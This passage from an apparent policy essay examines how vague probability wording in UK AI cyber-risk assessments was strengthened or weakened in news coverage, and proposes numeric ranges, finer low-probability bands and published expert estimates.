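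Ministers also drew on the institute's work. In *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told company leaders that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every four months". The AISI's 4.7-month estimate was narrower, because it covered only the length of tasks models could complete in one set of cyber-security tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a further condition, that the models could process only a limited amount of text.

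Rounding the doubling time from 4.7 months to four raises the implied yearly growth from a factor of about 5.9 to a factor of 8. The newest models also beat the institute's trend, so four months may have been closer to the truth. The letter's previous sentence was about cyber capabilities, which limits the claim for a careful reader, but a business leader could not have learned from the letter what was doubling.

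A week later Richard Horne of the NCSC gave a speech that could support either reading. According to The Guardian (2026), he spoke of a "perfect storm" of technological change and geopolitical tension, but also said that Britain was not seeing significant new attacks due to advanced AI. The Record reported that the rate of incidents had held fairly steady. ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* quoted his hope that AI could be "a net positive for cyber defence". His remark about new attacks described the situation in April and was not a forecast. In the same speech he warned that the most advanced AI would expose organisations that were not fixing gaps in their cyber security.

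### How wording could produce these readings

Undefined terms left writers the most room for change. "There is a risk that" and "could not rule out" give no probability, and writers turned them into "almost certainly" and "can now". There is no record of why they did so. If they had read "a 20 per cent chance" instead, they would have had to knowingly alter the number or drop it.

Dropped conditions and dates are just as well documented. Most of the articles that used the critical-systems judgement shortened it. ISMS.online also changed the judgement that fully automated attacks were "unlikely to 2027" to "unlikely before 2027". The original deadline was ambiguous, and the change fixed it at the earlier date. The ministers' letter shows that using numbers doesn't solve this problem, because the figure stayed roughly the same while the conditions were dropped.

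Directionality may have affected how readers understood the NCSC's 2025 assessment. "Unlikely" makes readers think of reasons why fully automated attacks won't happen, while "a realistic possibility" makes them think of reasons why critical systems will become more vulnerable. Readers could easily remember the first as a denial and the second as a prediction, even though the top of the Yardstick's "unlikely" band is only about five percentage points below the bottom of "a realistic possibility". Experiments found this effect with forecasts of floods and sea-level rise, so applying it to the NCSC's sentences is an inference.

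The severity effect is harder to detect in news coverage. The statement about biological weapons concerned one of the worst outcomes in the scientists' report, and writers made it much stronger when they retold it, as we would expect from the effect. But writers also choose the worst outcomes because people want to read about them. Only an experiment that kept the wording the same and varied the outcome could separate the two explanations.

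Some readers mistook confidence levels for likelihoods in assessments of COVID-19, but no clear case of this has come to light with AI assessments, and the NCSC's contain no confidence levels. Quinn's article comes closest, because he treated "We cannot say for sure", which describes missing evidence, partly as evidence of a weaker model. A reader could make the opposite mistake with METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods and take them to mean that misalignment is probable.

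Wide bands cause trouble even when everybody quotes the term correctly.

### A remote chance of catastrophe

Suppose an agency reports "a remote chance" of an AI-enabled attack that would cost the country £100 billion, and a minister is considering a £500 million programme that would prevent it. On the Yardstick, the analysts could mean 4 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

| | If the chance is 4% | If the chance is 0.01% |
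|---|---|---|
| Official term | remote chance | remote chance |
| Expected loss | £4 billion | £10 million |
| Value of the programme | saves eight times its cost | costs 50 times what it saves |

The expected loss differs 400-fold. A minister who pays for the programme and one who refuses can both defend the decision, because both of their figures fit the official definition of the term. Each may still accuse the other of misreading the assessment.

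The programme breaks even at a probability of 0.5 per cent (£500 million divided by £100 billion). Even if the analysts cannot choose between 1 and 3 per cent, they could still help by saying whether they think the probability is above or below 0.5 per cent. A government might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a ruinous event, which would lower the break-even point, but the two cases would still differ.

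The NCSC has so far used "remote chance" for something much less sensitive, universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. The width of the band does no harm there, because some organisations will almost certainly go without whether the chance is 4 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

### Explanations other than wording

Headline writers often seem to understand the term they leave out. The law firm Slaughter and May used the title *GCHQ warns that AI will increase the global cyber threat*, but began the text below it by stating that AI "will likely increase" the ransomware threat. Reuters also dropped the uncertainty from its headline but kept "likely" for ransomware in the text. In such cases the wording was clear enough to the writers, who made the headlines stronger because short, definite sentences attract readers. A press office that wants companies to improve their security has a similar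 motive. But TechRepublic's "may" shows that headlines don't always exaggerate.

A writer's existing views also affect how they read an assessment. Computing compared Mythos Preview with earlier models, so the results looked like a big advance. Quinn found the same results disappointing because he compared them with Anthropic's claims, which he thought were exaggerated. Neither comparison depended on a vague word in the institute's post.

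Policymakers may hold a view before they open any report. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* describes them as inclined to dismiss warnings of human extinction or permanent catastrophe as "overblown and speculative". This is one article's description, and it concerns the whole subject more than any particular sentence. Distrust can also lead people to dismiss a warning. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that their models had been behind cyber-security incidents, some commentators asked whether this was a publicity stunt. A numerical range would hardly have persuaded these commentators, because they doubted the companies.

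Some critics understand the warnings and still reject them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that nobody had yet observed the developments a catastrophe would require, such as AI that keeps improving itself or has its own strategic awareness. Bengio and colleagues agree that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control. The two sides disagree about what this implies for the future. The critics therefore consider the scenarios implausible, and they also call the whole idea a distraction from the power of technology companies. Bengio told Transformer in February 2026 that evidence was beginning to appear for concerns that had been only theoretical a year earlier. Better wording could make it easier to see where the two sides differ, but it could not settle the dispute.

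Vague wording plausibly explains the documented changes where the source gave no probability, but it is a poor explanation where the NCSC used a defined term and a writer replaced it with a stronger or weaker one. Even then, writers who treat "almost certainly" and "likely" as rough synonyms may not have noticed that they changed the meaning. Both kinds of change occur, but these examples are too few and too unsystematic to show which is more common.

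### What clearer reports could fix

An agency can start by having its analysts approve every sentence in which its press office claims to summarise their judgements. This check would probably have caught the "almost certainly" about AI developers. It would cost almost nothing and would address errors that no probability scale can prevent.

Printing the probability range in the sentence is the best-tested change to the wording. The critical-systems judgement could read: "If defences lag or stay as they are, there is a 40–50% chance (a realistic possibility) that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by the end of 2027." Numbers would make mistakes like CDO Magazine's less likely, because "95% or more" is hard to confuse with "55–75%". They would not have stopped The Independent from writing "will". A journalist may also copy the 40–50% and leave out the condition,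 as the ministers' letter shows. The analysts could guard against that by also giving an overall probability that accounts for the chance of a lag.

Where a term strongly suggests that an event will or won't happen, writers can state both chances: "There is about a 30% chance that somebody will develop fully automated advanced attacks by the end of 2027, and about a 70% chance that nobody will." The evidence for this approach comes from experiments on directionality, not from tests on AI reports. Stating both chances also helps analysts stay consistent, because they would have trouble following that sentence with a flat statement that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". However, it makes the sentence longer, and a partisan can still quote only half of it.

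Dangers with a probability below 5 per cent need finer bands, each with limits about ten times lower than those of the band before it. The table applies such a scale to the £100 billion catastrophe.

| Band | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | £1 billion to £5 billion |
| 0.1–1% | £100 million to £1 billion |
| 0.01–0.1% | £10 million to £100 million |
| Below 0.01% | less than £10 million |

The bands are better without verbal labels, since the surgical patients who chose their own words used "unlikely" for risks that differed by a factor of a hundred. The serious objection to the bands is that nobody can reliably place an unprecedented AI catastrophe in one of them. Analysts who can't choose a single band could give a range that spans several, such as "between 0.01% and 5%, and we cannot narrow it further". The minister would then know that the £500 million decision depends on something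 the analysts don't know, and that research to narrow the range might be worth paying for before deciding.

Where experts disagree, a report can print all their estimates. Suppose that 20 experts are asked about the same catastrophe. Eight of them say 0.01 per cent, eight say 1 per cent and four say 10 per cent. The median is 1 per cent, but the average is:

(8 × 0.01% + 8 × 1% + 4 × 10%) ÷ 20 = 2.4%

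Four people account for more than 80 per cent of that average. Sceptical readers will want to know why those four are so worried, and worried readers why eight others put the danger a thousand times lower. They could not ask these questions if the report gave only the average or said only that experts disagree. A newspaper could still report that experts see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, but its readers could check how many of the experts hold that view.
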